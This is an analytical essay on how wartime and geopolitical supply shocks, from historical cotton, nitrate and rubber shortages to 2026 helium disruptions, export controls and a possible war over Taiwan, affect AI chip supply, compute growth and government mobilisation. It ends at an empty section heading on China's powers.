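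This is very good evidence that a shortage can change the direction of invention. The shortage may also have slightly raised the rate of invention, since patents for preparing and spinning cotton rose overall while those in other industries did not. But better gins did not prevent a depression in the industry that left hundreds of thousands of people out of work or on short time. Production recovered when the war ended, and by the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports was back to its pre-war level.

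### German nitrates

Explosives need nitric acid, which German chemical companies made mostly from nitrate mined in Chile before 1914. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) reports that Chile supplied 116,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen Germany used in 1913, mainly as fertiliser. Only 4,000 tons came from BASF's new Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. The British navy cut off the Chilean supply in December 1914. The German army had captured more than 20,000 tons of nitrate at Antwerp, but explosives makers had needed about that much in November alone.

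Germany already had a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber and Robert Le Rossignol had shown in 1909 that the process worked, and BASF spent the next few years finding a cheap catalyst and a steel vessel that would not burst. Its factory at Oppau opened in September 1913 and made 20 tons of ammonia a day. Turning ammonia into concentrated nitric acid was less developed. Chemists knew the reaction, but nobody had made it profitable on a large scale.

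In January 1915 the government gave BASF a subsidy of six million marks to expand, and in May BASF began making concentrated acid. In April 1917 it opened a second ammonia works at Leuna, less than a year after construction began. By 1918 the two works made 650 tons of ammonia a day, or about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, far more than Germany had bought from Chile. Use of an older process, which takes a great deal of electricity to make a nitrogen compound called cyanamide, also grew about twentyfold.

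At first, the war probably sped up ammonia production less than these figures suggest. BASF had already planned to make 130,000 tons of ammonium sulphate fertiliser a year by the end of 1915, which would have taken about 92 tons of ammonia a day. In January 1916 its Oppau plant was making 80 tons a day. The growth after that seems much less likely to have happened in peacetime.

Most of the nitrogen went into explosives, so German farms ran short of fertiliser. Bastias Saavedra's *Nitrate* cites the view that Germany would have run out of munitions and lost the war by 1915 without synthetic nitrogen. The synthetic product later replaced Chilean nitrate as the world's main source of nitrogen.

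### American rubber

The United States was unprepared when Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97 per cent of its natural rubber, although many people had foreseen the danger. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023) reports that the American stockpile peaked at about 634,000 long tons in April 1942 (a long ton is slightly more than a metric ton). The country had used 781,000 long tons in 1941, and it imported only about 146,000 a year from 1942 to 1945. At the 1941 rate of use, the stockpile and imports together would have lasted about a year.

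German chemists had already developed a good synthetic rubber, Buna-S, and American companies had brought their government preliminary plans for synthetic rubber plants in August 1940. But Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies, doubted that the United States needed a large stockpile of rubber or more than a few experimental plants. When a warehouse holding at least 15,000 tons of rubber burned down in October 1941, he reportedly said it was a good thing the government had insured it.

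Synthetic rubber also took several steps. Manufacturers needed factories to make the chemicals butadiene and styrene, and more factories to combine them. Tyre makers then had to learn to use the product. The companies agreed to share their trade secrets. Output rose from about 3,300 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 by 1945, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). The government owned about 51 plants, which cost roughly $700 million.

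American wartime output of synthetic rubber nearly matched, by weight, all the natural rubber the country used in 1941. But manufacturers had to blend in natural rubber for almost every product, and by the end of 1944 the natural stockpile was below 94,000 long tons. The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the country would have run out of natural rubber if the war had continued into 1946. The war almost certainly brought forward the American synthetic rubber industry by years, since natural rubber had been too cheap for it to compete. But Field also partly blames the shortage for the wartime fall in manufacturing productivity.

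### Warnings about the Iran war

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 caused a supply shock for the AI industry. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. In March it also struck Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produces about a third of the world's helium. Chip makers use helium to cool silicon wafers, and no affordable gas works as well. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chip makers bought nearly 88 per cent of their rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

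Many of the early forecasts were alarming. *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*, which *The Straits Times* reprinted from the *Financial Times* in March, warned that chip production could eventually "seize up". It quoted the strategist Marko Papic, who expected chip production to suffer severely unless the Strait of Hormuz reopened within a month. Taiwan got more than a third of its LNG from the Middle East and kept only about 11 days' supply in reserve. South Korea, whose companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory for AI chips, also depended heavily on Gulf fuel.

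Money was another worry. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* listed higher interest rates and the possible loss of investment from Gulf states, whose funds had probably put billions of dollars into American AI companies. Hindustan Times' *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* predicted more trouble for Nvidia and data centre owners than for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

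Shobhankita Reddy and Bharath Reddy argued in The Indian Express' *West Asia war has exposed the fragility of our trillion-dollar AI investment* that chip makers could outbid other buyers for helium. They worried more about energy prices than about helium.

### What had happened by November

CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported in October that the spot price of helium had tripled during the shortage. In November one American chip maker said a supplier was restricting its deliveries. But a chemist interviewed in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant.

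Stocks alone can't explain this. According to reports in the spring, South Korean chip makers had enough helium to last either until June or for about six months, so they would have run out by October without new deliveries. Much of the new supply came from the United States, which by July was the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chip makers use only about a fifth of the world's helium, and even without Qatar the supply was more than three times what they needed. But if nobody had raised production, other users would have had to cut their consumption by about 40 per cent for chip makers to get all they needed. The Reddys' forecast has held up well so far, though Qatar expects to need at least three years to repair Ras Laffan fully.

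Fuel also kept arriving, at a higher price. According to Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026), a ceasefire on 8 April and an agreement in June revived some traffic through the strait before the truce collapsed in July. American LNG exports reached record levels. By October the Gulf's crude oil exports had recovered to 82 per cent of their pre-war volume, although Iran was still attacking tankers in late November. The closure was not continuous, so it did not fully test Papic's forecast.

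Memory chips became scarce and expensive, but The Indian Express noted in March that their prices had already multiplied before the war. The main manufacturers had moved production to high-bandwidth memory, a fast, profitable kind placed beside AI processors. Higher energy costs may have raised prices further, but nobody has separated the two effects.

Sales of AI chips kept growing. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) covers the three months to late July, well after the spring deadlines. Planned spending on data centres also rose. The Straits Times reported a forecast of $650 billion for 2026. Tom's Hardware later counted about $725 billion for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, although the two figures may not cover the same companies.

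The best AI models kept improving at about the usual rate. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or nearly 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but because of safety concerns, not a lack of chips.

The effect on Gulf investment is less clear. Some Gulf governments have less money to spare. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of press reports, cites a forecast that Bahrain's economy will shrink by 11.3 per cent this year. But the largest funds belong to Bahrain's richer neighbours, and an investor can cut future commitments long before a developer runs short of cash.

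### Why a steady trend can hide a loss

The war may still have affected AI. Nvidia could have had a record quarter and still sold several per cent fewer chips than it would have without the war. Higher prices could also have raised its revenue while output grew more slowly.

A chip shortage also takes time to affect new models, because an advanced chip takes months to make and package, and someone then has to install it before a developer can train a model on it. The models released in September 2026 probably relied mostly on chips made before the war. A shortage in the summer might not affect new models until 2027.

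A two-month delay could be hard to see in Epoch's top score. It would leave the score about 2.3 points below its trend (14 points a year × 2/12), and the score already moves in jumps because companies release their best models at irregular intervals. The evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that chip production would soon stop, but too weak to rule out a delay of a month or two.

Hospitals and university laboratories also need helium, and the price tripled for buyers who could not afford to outbid a chip maker.

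### Chips for Russia

Governments can also cut off a rival's supply with export controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers.

Russia has not come close to replacing these chips with its own. In 2025 a Russian centre completed a machine for printing chips at the 350-nanometre level, which leading manufacturers had reached in the mid-1990s. The Nvidia A100 chips in Yandex's supercomputers are 7-nanometre products. (These labels are names for generations more than exact measurements, but smaller is more advanced.)

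Smuggling has helped Russia much more. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers in five months. Each server can hold eight AI processors, so this one route may have supplied nearly 8,900. That is more than twice as many as in Yandex's three supercomputers, but few for a frontier developer.

Russian companies can also start from other people's models. T-Bank, for instance, built its T-Pro model on an open-weight model from Alibaba, which saved it most of the cost of training from scratch. This may explain why Russia seems to be only a few years behind in AI even though its chip factories are decades behind.

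### China's replacement chips

China is a harder case to judge, because it has a large chip industry and its companies never lost all access to American chips. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many machines for making them. Nvidia then sold China slower versions until the US government restricted those too. The rules have changed several times since, and in late 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a fairly powerful older chip. But in its August 2026 sales forecast, Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

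The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips without ASML's best machines, which it has never been able to buy. It uses older machines to print a pattern in several passes, a method that engineers elsewhere already knew but that is slow and wastes more chips. Stockpiled foreign parts helped as well. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei had obtained more than 2 million AI processor parts from TSMC through intermediaries, so some of the output credited to Huawei was made in Taiwan.

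Estimates of Huawei's production vary. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Even the higher number is small after adjusting for the chips' speed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. McGuire supports export controls, but his conclusion does not depend on a low estimate of Huawei's production.

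Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. A clear gap remained in September 2026, when Xiaomi claimed a score of 46 for its best open-weight model on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's leading model scored 58 on the same index.

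Huawei's chips have not filled the gap left by the controls. Chinese developers have trained many of their best models on Nvidia chips that they bought before the bans, smuggled in or rented abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. When DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips in 2025, it ran into so many problems that it went back to Nvidia's for training, according to the *Financial Times*. Without the controls, China's lag might have been shorter than seven months, or Chinese companies might even have led, in which case the controls set them back by more than seven months.

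The shortage did encourage invention of the kind Hanlon found in cotton. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Its engineers redesigned the training so that the chips exchanged less data. They published their methods, and developers with better chips can use many of them. American controls may therefore have slowed Chinese developers while adding a little to algorithmic progress everywhere. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

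China will probably find it much harder to replace ASML's machines than to redesign a training method. The physics is well known, but the machines need light sources, mirrors and measuring equipment that very few companies can make. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

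## What a war over Taiwan would do to AI computing

Fighting in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia destroyed data centres in 2026 and made helium and fuel more expensive, but the factories that make AI chips kept running. Most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. American officials believe China's president, Xi Jinping, wants his armed forces to be ready to take the island by 2027, though many defence planners doubt an attack could come so soon. A war there would threaten the supply of new chips to almost every AI developer.

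### Making and packaging the chips

To make an AI chip, a factory, or "fab", prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into dies, the bare processors. Memory makers, mostly in South Korea, produce high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then mounts the dies and the memory close together so they can exchange data quickly. Most leading AI chips use CoWoS, a packaging method that TSMC developed.

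TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, and Samsung and Intel make the rest, according to Mint's *'No more wafers'* (December 2026). Its share of sales among companies that only make chips for others, including older and simpler chips, reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a TrendForce estimate in Focus Taiwan. TSMC also does almost all advanced packaging, according to CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report.

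In 2025 packaging and memory limited AI chip production more than processor supply did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent, by value, of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor dies. Much of the remaining die supply went into phones and ordinary computers. In a war, a government could tell factories outside Taiwan to make AI processors instead of phone chips, but the processors would still have to be packaged somewhere.

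### What factories elsewhere could supply

The consultant Handel Jones estimates that TSMC's first factory in Arizona handles about 30,000 wafers a month, while its factories in Taiwan handle 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers. He puts Arizona's share of TSMC's supply at 10 to 12 per cent (United Daily News 2026, citing the *New York Times*). The Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, about two generations behind the best, and TSMC flies them all to Taiwan for packaging.

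If the Arizona factory had made only AI processors in 2025, it might have supplied most of the dies that AI companies used that year, since they needed such a small share of the world total. Demand has grown since then, so the factory would cover less of it today, and it doesn't yet have the 3-nanometre process used for Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin. Even so, the comparison suggests that packaging is the more urgent gap. The AI industry could lose nearly all of its new supply without enough packaging plants and memory outside Taiwan, but much less than 90 per cent if it had them.

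The gap should narrow over the next few years. TSMC's second Arizona factory, which will make 3-nanometre chips, is due to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the third factory will start receiving equipment in September 2027. TSMC also plans at least two packaging plants on the site. When the $265 billion project is complete, about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026). But Taiwan requires TSMC to keep its overseas factories at least a generation behind those at home.

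Samsung and Intel could help, but both have struggled to find customers for their most advanced processes. According to industry executives in Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a *New York Times* investigation from early 2026, American-made chips cost over 25 per cent more. Samsung's new factory in Texas had no customer until Tesla signed a contract in July 2025. Intel has leading-edge factories in the United States and does its own advanced packaging, but a designer would have to rework a chip intended for TSMC before Intel could make it, because each manufacturer's process has its own rules.

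China's factories would have the hardest time replacing Taiwan, because Huawei's output of AI chips is still tiny next to Nvidia's.

### Blockade, capture and destruction

A blockade could stop production without damaging any factories. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and many of the chemicals and parts that chip makers use. Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026) noted this weakness during the war in the Gulf. The factories also could not ship finished chips. If the blockade ended quickly, they could probably restart within months.

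The harm to AI developers would depend mostly on how long the disruption lasted. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a minor conflict in which China tries to "quarantine" Taiwan's main ports for several weeks and American warships escort merchant ships through. Companies could probably get through that with the chips they had in stock. According to a confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry, which Mickle describes, many of the biggest technology companies had enough chips for several months. A year-long blockade would be far worse. In a 2024 study excerpted in The Columbian, Bloomberg Economics assumed that a blockade would cut world output of phones and other advanced electronics by 60 per cent, and that a war that also disrupted supplies from South Korea would cut it by 85 per cent.

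China might instead capture the factories intact, but bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* points out that they depend on software support, engineers and foreign suppliers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. Even if the machines still worked, China would need TSMC's engineers to cooperate and would have to find substitutes for foreign spare parts. If China did get the factories running, the United States would have lost its main chip supplier to its main rival. This would be the worst outcome for the American lead in AI, but it is probably also the least likely.

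A war could also destroy the factories, either by accident or because one side wanted to deny them to the other. They are easy to damage because their machines work to tolerances of a few nanometres and need very clean air. An expert quoted by Tom's Hardware thought a single well-placed missile could make it impossible to get a new iPhone for three years. This is an opinion about one company's phones, but it suggests that a little physical damage might be enough to cause a long shortage.

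All of these cases would also hurt the economy that pays for AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war would reduce world output by $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent, in its first year, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Bloomberg estimated that GDP would fall by 6.6 per cent in America and 11 per cent in China (Insurance Journal, 2026). The 2022 industry report gave larger falls, of 11 and 16 per cent. A blockade would cost the world less, at $2.7 trillion, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace (Vision of Humanity).

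At first, the loss of money would probably matter less than the loss of chips, because developers would have too few chips to buy anyway. The loss of money would matter more later, when companies had to build new factories during a deep recession.

### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of how long a war over Taiwan would set back chip production range from 20 months to 15 years, partly because they measure different things. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* (2025) cites both figures. The lower one is the time other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. The higher one comes from an older discussion, which predicted that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s and stay there for perhaps 15 years. That prediction assumed the world would have to rebuild factories, tools and skills together.

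Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing all of Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. The estimate covers older chips as well as advanced ones, so a government that cared only about AI could start with a smaller programme. But it also predates the AI boom, and TSMC has built a lot of capacity since.

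TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, began building it in 2021 and started producing chips for customers there around the beginning of 2025. That took more than four years in peacetime, with experienced engineers from Taiwan and every supplier available. A crash programme could build several factories at once and pay whatever it took, but it would face the same limits as earlier ones. ASML could not quickly multiply its output of machines, and many of the people who know how to run a leading-edge factory live in Taiwan.

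Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, even without a war (*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, 2025). Tom's Hardware gives an estimate of at least 20 years for full independence from both Taiwan and China, but that is a much harder goal than getting enough AI chips.

The 15-year estimate looks too pessimistic for AI, since TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung and Intel can already make some of the chips. The 20-month estimate looks too optimistic if TSMC's Taiwanese factories are destroyed, because replacing them would require matching TSMC's volume as well as its technology. If that happened in the next year or two, a partial recovery in about three years and a full recovery in five or more seem plausible, though nobody has tested any of these figures.

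### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1 unit of compute today and, without a war, would add 1.5 units over the next year, for a total of 2.5. If a war cuts off 90 per cent of that new supply, the developer adds only 0.15 units and ends the year with 1.15.

Algorithmic progress makes that compute more useful. Suppose that better methods let the developer get three times as much from each unit after a year. Its "effective compute" (compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) then depends on:

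effective growth = [1 + 1.5 × (1 − L)] × A

Here L is the share of new supply lost and A is the gain from algorithms. Without a war, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. With the war, it grows by a factor of 1.15 × 3 = 3.45, less than half as much.

The developer's effective compute still grows 3.45 times during the year of war, because a blockade of Taiwan doesn't remove the chips already in American data centres. At the peacetime rate, that growth would have taken about 7.4 months, so the war delays the developer by about 4.6 months.

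The assumed rate of algorithmic progress, 3 times a year, is close to a published but uncertain estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. The table shows how the result changes if the war also slows algorithmic progress from 3 to 2 times a year. The figures in brackets convert each result to months of peacetime progress.

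| New supply lost | Compute after a year | Growth with algorithms at 3× | Growth with algorithms at 2× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 7.5× (12 months) | 5× (9.6 months) |
| 60% | 1.6 | 4.8× (9.3 months) | 3.2× (6.9 months) |
| 90% | 1.15 | 3.45× (7.4 months) | 2.3× (5 months) |
| All | 1 | 3× (6.5 months) | 2× (4.1 months) |

The loss also depends on how fast compute would have grown. If it would have risen to only 1.5 times its starting level, losing 90 per cent of the new supply would leave it at 1.05 times, and effective growth would fall from 4.5 to 3.15 times. The delay would be less than three months. A Taiwan war would therefore do the most damage during a building boom, when developers depend most on chips they don't have yet.

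A longer war costs more, but the delay grows more slowly than the calendar. If the developer received only 0.15 units every year for five years, it would have 1.75 units of compute. It would then be about two years behind the peacetime trend with algorithms at 3 times a year, or three years behind at 2 times. (This assumes that compute would otherwise have kept growing 2.5 times a year throughout, which is unlikely. A slower trend would make the delay shorter.)

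The first year might be better than the table suggests, because the example leaves out chips already in transit and in stock, which would keep arriving for some months. However, effective compute is a poor measure of what users can do. A company that finds a better way to train models but has no new chips may be unable to offer the new model to all its customers.

### Why better methods also need chips

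Algorithmic progress depends on chips, because researchers need them to test their ideas. After a war began, researchers would compete for chips with paying customers and perhaps with the armed forces.

Suppose the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the compute available for experiments. The developer in the example ends the year with 1.15 units instead of the planned 2.5, or 46 per cent. The square root of 0.46 is about 0.68, so progress would run at 68 per cent of its normal speed, and a gain of 3 times a year would shrink to 3^0.68, or about 2.1 times. If speed were directly proportional to compute, the gain would be only about 1.7 times. These figures overstate the slowdown in the first year because they apply the year-end shortage to the whole year.

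Shortages can also push researchers towards better methods, as when DeepSeek redesigned its training under American export controls. The square root may therefore understate progress on methods that save compute, and overstate progress on discoveries that need very large experiments. Nobody has measured what happens to algorithmic progress when a leading developer suddenly loses most of its expected compute, so the column that assumes algorithmic progress of 2 times a year is an informed guess.

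### Who would lead afterwards

The United States would start with far more chips than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the AI supercomputing power it could identify worldwide, about 75 per cent was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data covered only a small part of the world's total, and China has reasons to hide its machines, but five to one is a reasonable initial estimate.

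As an illustration, suppose the United States starts with 100 units of AI computing power and China with 20. Without a war, the American stock would have grown by 150 units in a year, to 250. Losing 90 per cent of that growth leaves 15 new units. If Chinese factories can supply about 4 per cent of the 150 units American companies had expected, in line with Chris McGuire's estimate for Huawei, China adds 6. After a year of war, the United States would have 115 units and China 26.

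The result after that depends on which country expands production faster. If American supply stays at 15 units a year while China doubles its output every year, China overtakes in the fifth year, with 206 units to 175. If both double their output each year, the United States has 565 units by then to China's 206. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reaches the same conclusion qualitatively. It also predicts that the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, so China would lose some of its supply too.

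China's output could be lower than in this example. Huawei has relied partly on processor parts made by TSMC, and a war that disrupted South Korean memory production would hurt both China and the United States. Either side might also attack the other's factories. If both lost their factories, the United States would still have the larger stock of chips.

Another LessWrong post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (2025), is more pessimistic about the American lead. It simulates one leading American and one leading Chinese company, using figures from AI 2027, a well-known fictional forecast. In May 2025, the American company has about nine times as much compute as the Chinese one. In the simulation, an invasion cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of up to 18, and in several versions China catches up or nearly does.

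But the simulation doesn't cut the Chinese company's supply. Its compute keeps growing fivefold each year, even though the post says the war would force both countries to rely on their own chips. The Chinese gains therefore come largely from the assumption that only one side loses supply. The post does usefully distinguish two versions. In one, progress depends on the square root of a company's compute, while in the other it is directly proportional to compute, as it might be if AI systems did most of the research. A chip shortage matters much more in the second version, and it would matter more each year as AI took over more of the work.

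### How forecasters treat a war

Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive leave out war or mention it only in passing. An early exception was *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023) by Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer. They set a demanding test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which had to be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They listed ten conditions for this to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met. One was that war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would not derail progress, and they gave this a 70 per cent chance.

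Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4 per cent. This figure is low mainly because of technical and economic conditions, such as the cost of running the models. Leaving out the war condition raises it only to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.6 per cent. The 70 per cent is a useful record of how two forecasters judged the risk in 2023, but it covers two decades and every kind of war, so it is not an estimate of the chance of peace over Taiwan in the next few years.

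*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that if advanced AI arrives only in the 2030s, a war over Taiwan could easily come first and for other reasons. China had reasons to want the island long before anyone cared about AI chips, though forecasters often imagine that it would attack because of AI. The author asks forecasters to state whether they have allowed for this, and concedes that the argument is weaker for anyone who is confident that advanced AI will arrive before 2030.

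The post cites Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money. In 2025 its users gave a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The author thought 22 per cent might be a bit high and had bet against it. The markets probably did not count a blockade, which could cut off chips just as effectively, so even accurate odds of an invasion would leave out part of the risk to AI. No invasion had begun by early December 2026, so the odds of one by the end of 2027 should have fallen unless traders had learned something that made it seem more likely.

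Traders on another Manifold market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance at 18 per cent in December 2025, so they thought damage to chip supply would probably outweigh any boost from military research. This is weak evidence. The market cancels all bets if there is no war, so traders have little reason to study the question carefully. If there is a war, the market's creator plans to settle the bets using a forecast from another site, Metaculus. A change in that forecast would show only what forecasters believed after the war started, and they might have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. As one commenter wrote, nobody could observe how AI would have developed without the war.

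### Why a median can hide the risk

Forecasters usually publish the median of their AI timeline, the date by which they think advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving. That date can stay the same even when war adds a serious risk of delay.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a war, advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2028, 20 per cent in 2029, 40 per cent in 2030, 20 per cent in 2031 and 10 per cent in 2032. Both the mean and the median are 2030. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a war that delays AI by three years, the mean becomes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years later, or about seven months. But AI still has a 56 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so the median year does not change.

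The median arrival date would not change even if the war delayed AI by 15 years, because 80 per cent of cases involve no war. The mean would move by three years. If the war instead delayed AI by three years, the chance that it arrives after 2032 would rise from zero to 14 per cent. Governments that have to prepare for late arrival and investors with loans to repay would care about this risk.

This doesn't hold for every forecast. If the forecaster had spread the probability evenly over 20 years, the same risk would move both the median and the mean by about 0.6 years. The median understates the risk most when the forecaster is fairly sure of the date.

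The calculation also assumes that war is equally likely whether AI arrives early or late. If fast progress in American AI made China more likely to attack, war would mostly delay the earliest arrival dates, and the forecaster couldn't apply the same 20 per cent chance of war to every date.

### AI as a motive for attack

For years, many people in Taiwan and abroad thought Taiwan's chip industry protected it, because China bought Taiwanese chips too and an attack would damage China's own economy. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have weakened this "silicon shield". The less China can buy from TSMC, the less it loses if TSMC's factories stop, while the United States still gets nearly all its best AI chips from them.

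The danger in their account comes from what Chinese leaders believe about AI. If they thought the United States was close to an AI advantage that China could never match, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to prevent that and gain the island. They might also feel pressure to attack in the next few years, because cutting off Taiwan will do less harm to American AI as chip production in Arizona grows.

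Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision to attack, more than AI. They list a weak economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and the army's lack of combat experience as reasons for Chinese caution. China's leaders may also think that Silicon Valley exaggerates how close AGI is. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that joint investment in AI chips could instead strengthen the shield by giving the United States more reason to defend Taiwan.

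An attack would also be an unreliable way to slow American AI. In the worked example, the United States loses 90 per cent of its new chips and falls about five to seven months behind where it would have been after the first year. American companies would keep their existing chips and models, and the government might respond by spending far more on AI. China would risk a war with the United States, perhaps a nuclear one, for a delay that could be short. The risk would not be worth taking unless Chinese leaders thought a few months would decide the contest, and some American officials and executives have talked as if that were true.

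A blockade might appeal more to China's leaders. The 2025 post suggests that China could demand looser export controls, or even access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for letting trade resume. An American government that did not consider advanced AI important might accept. China would then improve its position in AI without destroying the factories, and the world's supply of chips might recover within months.

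## Government mobilisation of AI companies

A government that lost most of its supply of new AI chips would have to get more out of the chips already in the country. In the United States, a few private companies own most of those chips. The government could make these companies serve it first or combine their chips for one very large training run. It could also give data centres priority for electricity and materials, waive permits, pay for research and assign staff.

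These measures address different bottlenecks. Priority for electrical transformers helps only a company whose chips are waiting for power, and a permit waiver saves time only if the permit is delaying construction.

### What American law allows

The main American law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII lets companies make voluntary agreements with each other and lets the government keep a reserve of executives it can call into service. The voluntary agreements matter most for pooling chips. The Conference Board, a business research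 group, points out that they let companies coordinate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

The president can use Title I to ration a material among civilian buyers only if he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips would probably pass this test during a war over Taiwan. But Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the president couldn't use it to move a researcher from one company to another.

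The original Act also let the government requisition property and control prices and wages. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Another law lets the president take over factories in wartime if their owners refuse military orders, but a data centre may not count as a factory. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills. Congress could grant broader powers quickly in a major war, so these limits matter most in its first weeks or in a smaller conflict.

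Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A temporary funding law extended them, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). A House committee had voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the powers for five years but might narrow the use of Title I.

The government has made little use of the Act for AI. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Trump administration has since used the Act mainly for weapons, minerals and energy. In June 2026 the administration used it to rebuild weapon stocks that the war with Iran had depleted (The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026)).

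Some of the energy projects could help data centres too. In April Trump declared transformers and transmission lines essential to national defence, which made them eligible for money under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department offered up to $50 million for a two-year project to add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. That capacity is about 6 per cent of the power the planned AI campus in the UAE would need. Other money went to coal plants and a gas pipeline.

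An order under Title I of the Defense Production Act decides who gets the next electrical transformer, but it doesn't increase the number the factory makes. The administration faced a similar problem with fuel in October 2026. It said that money under the Act would raise refinery output and lower prices, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts were sceptical.

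### China's powers

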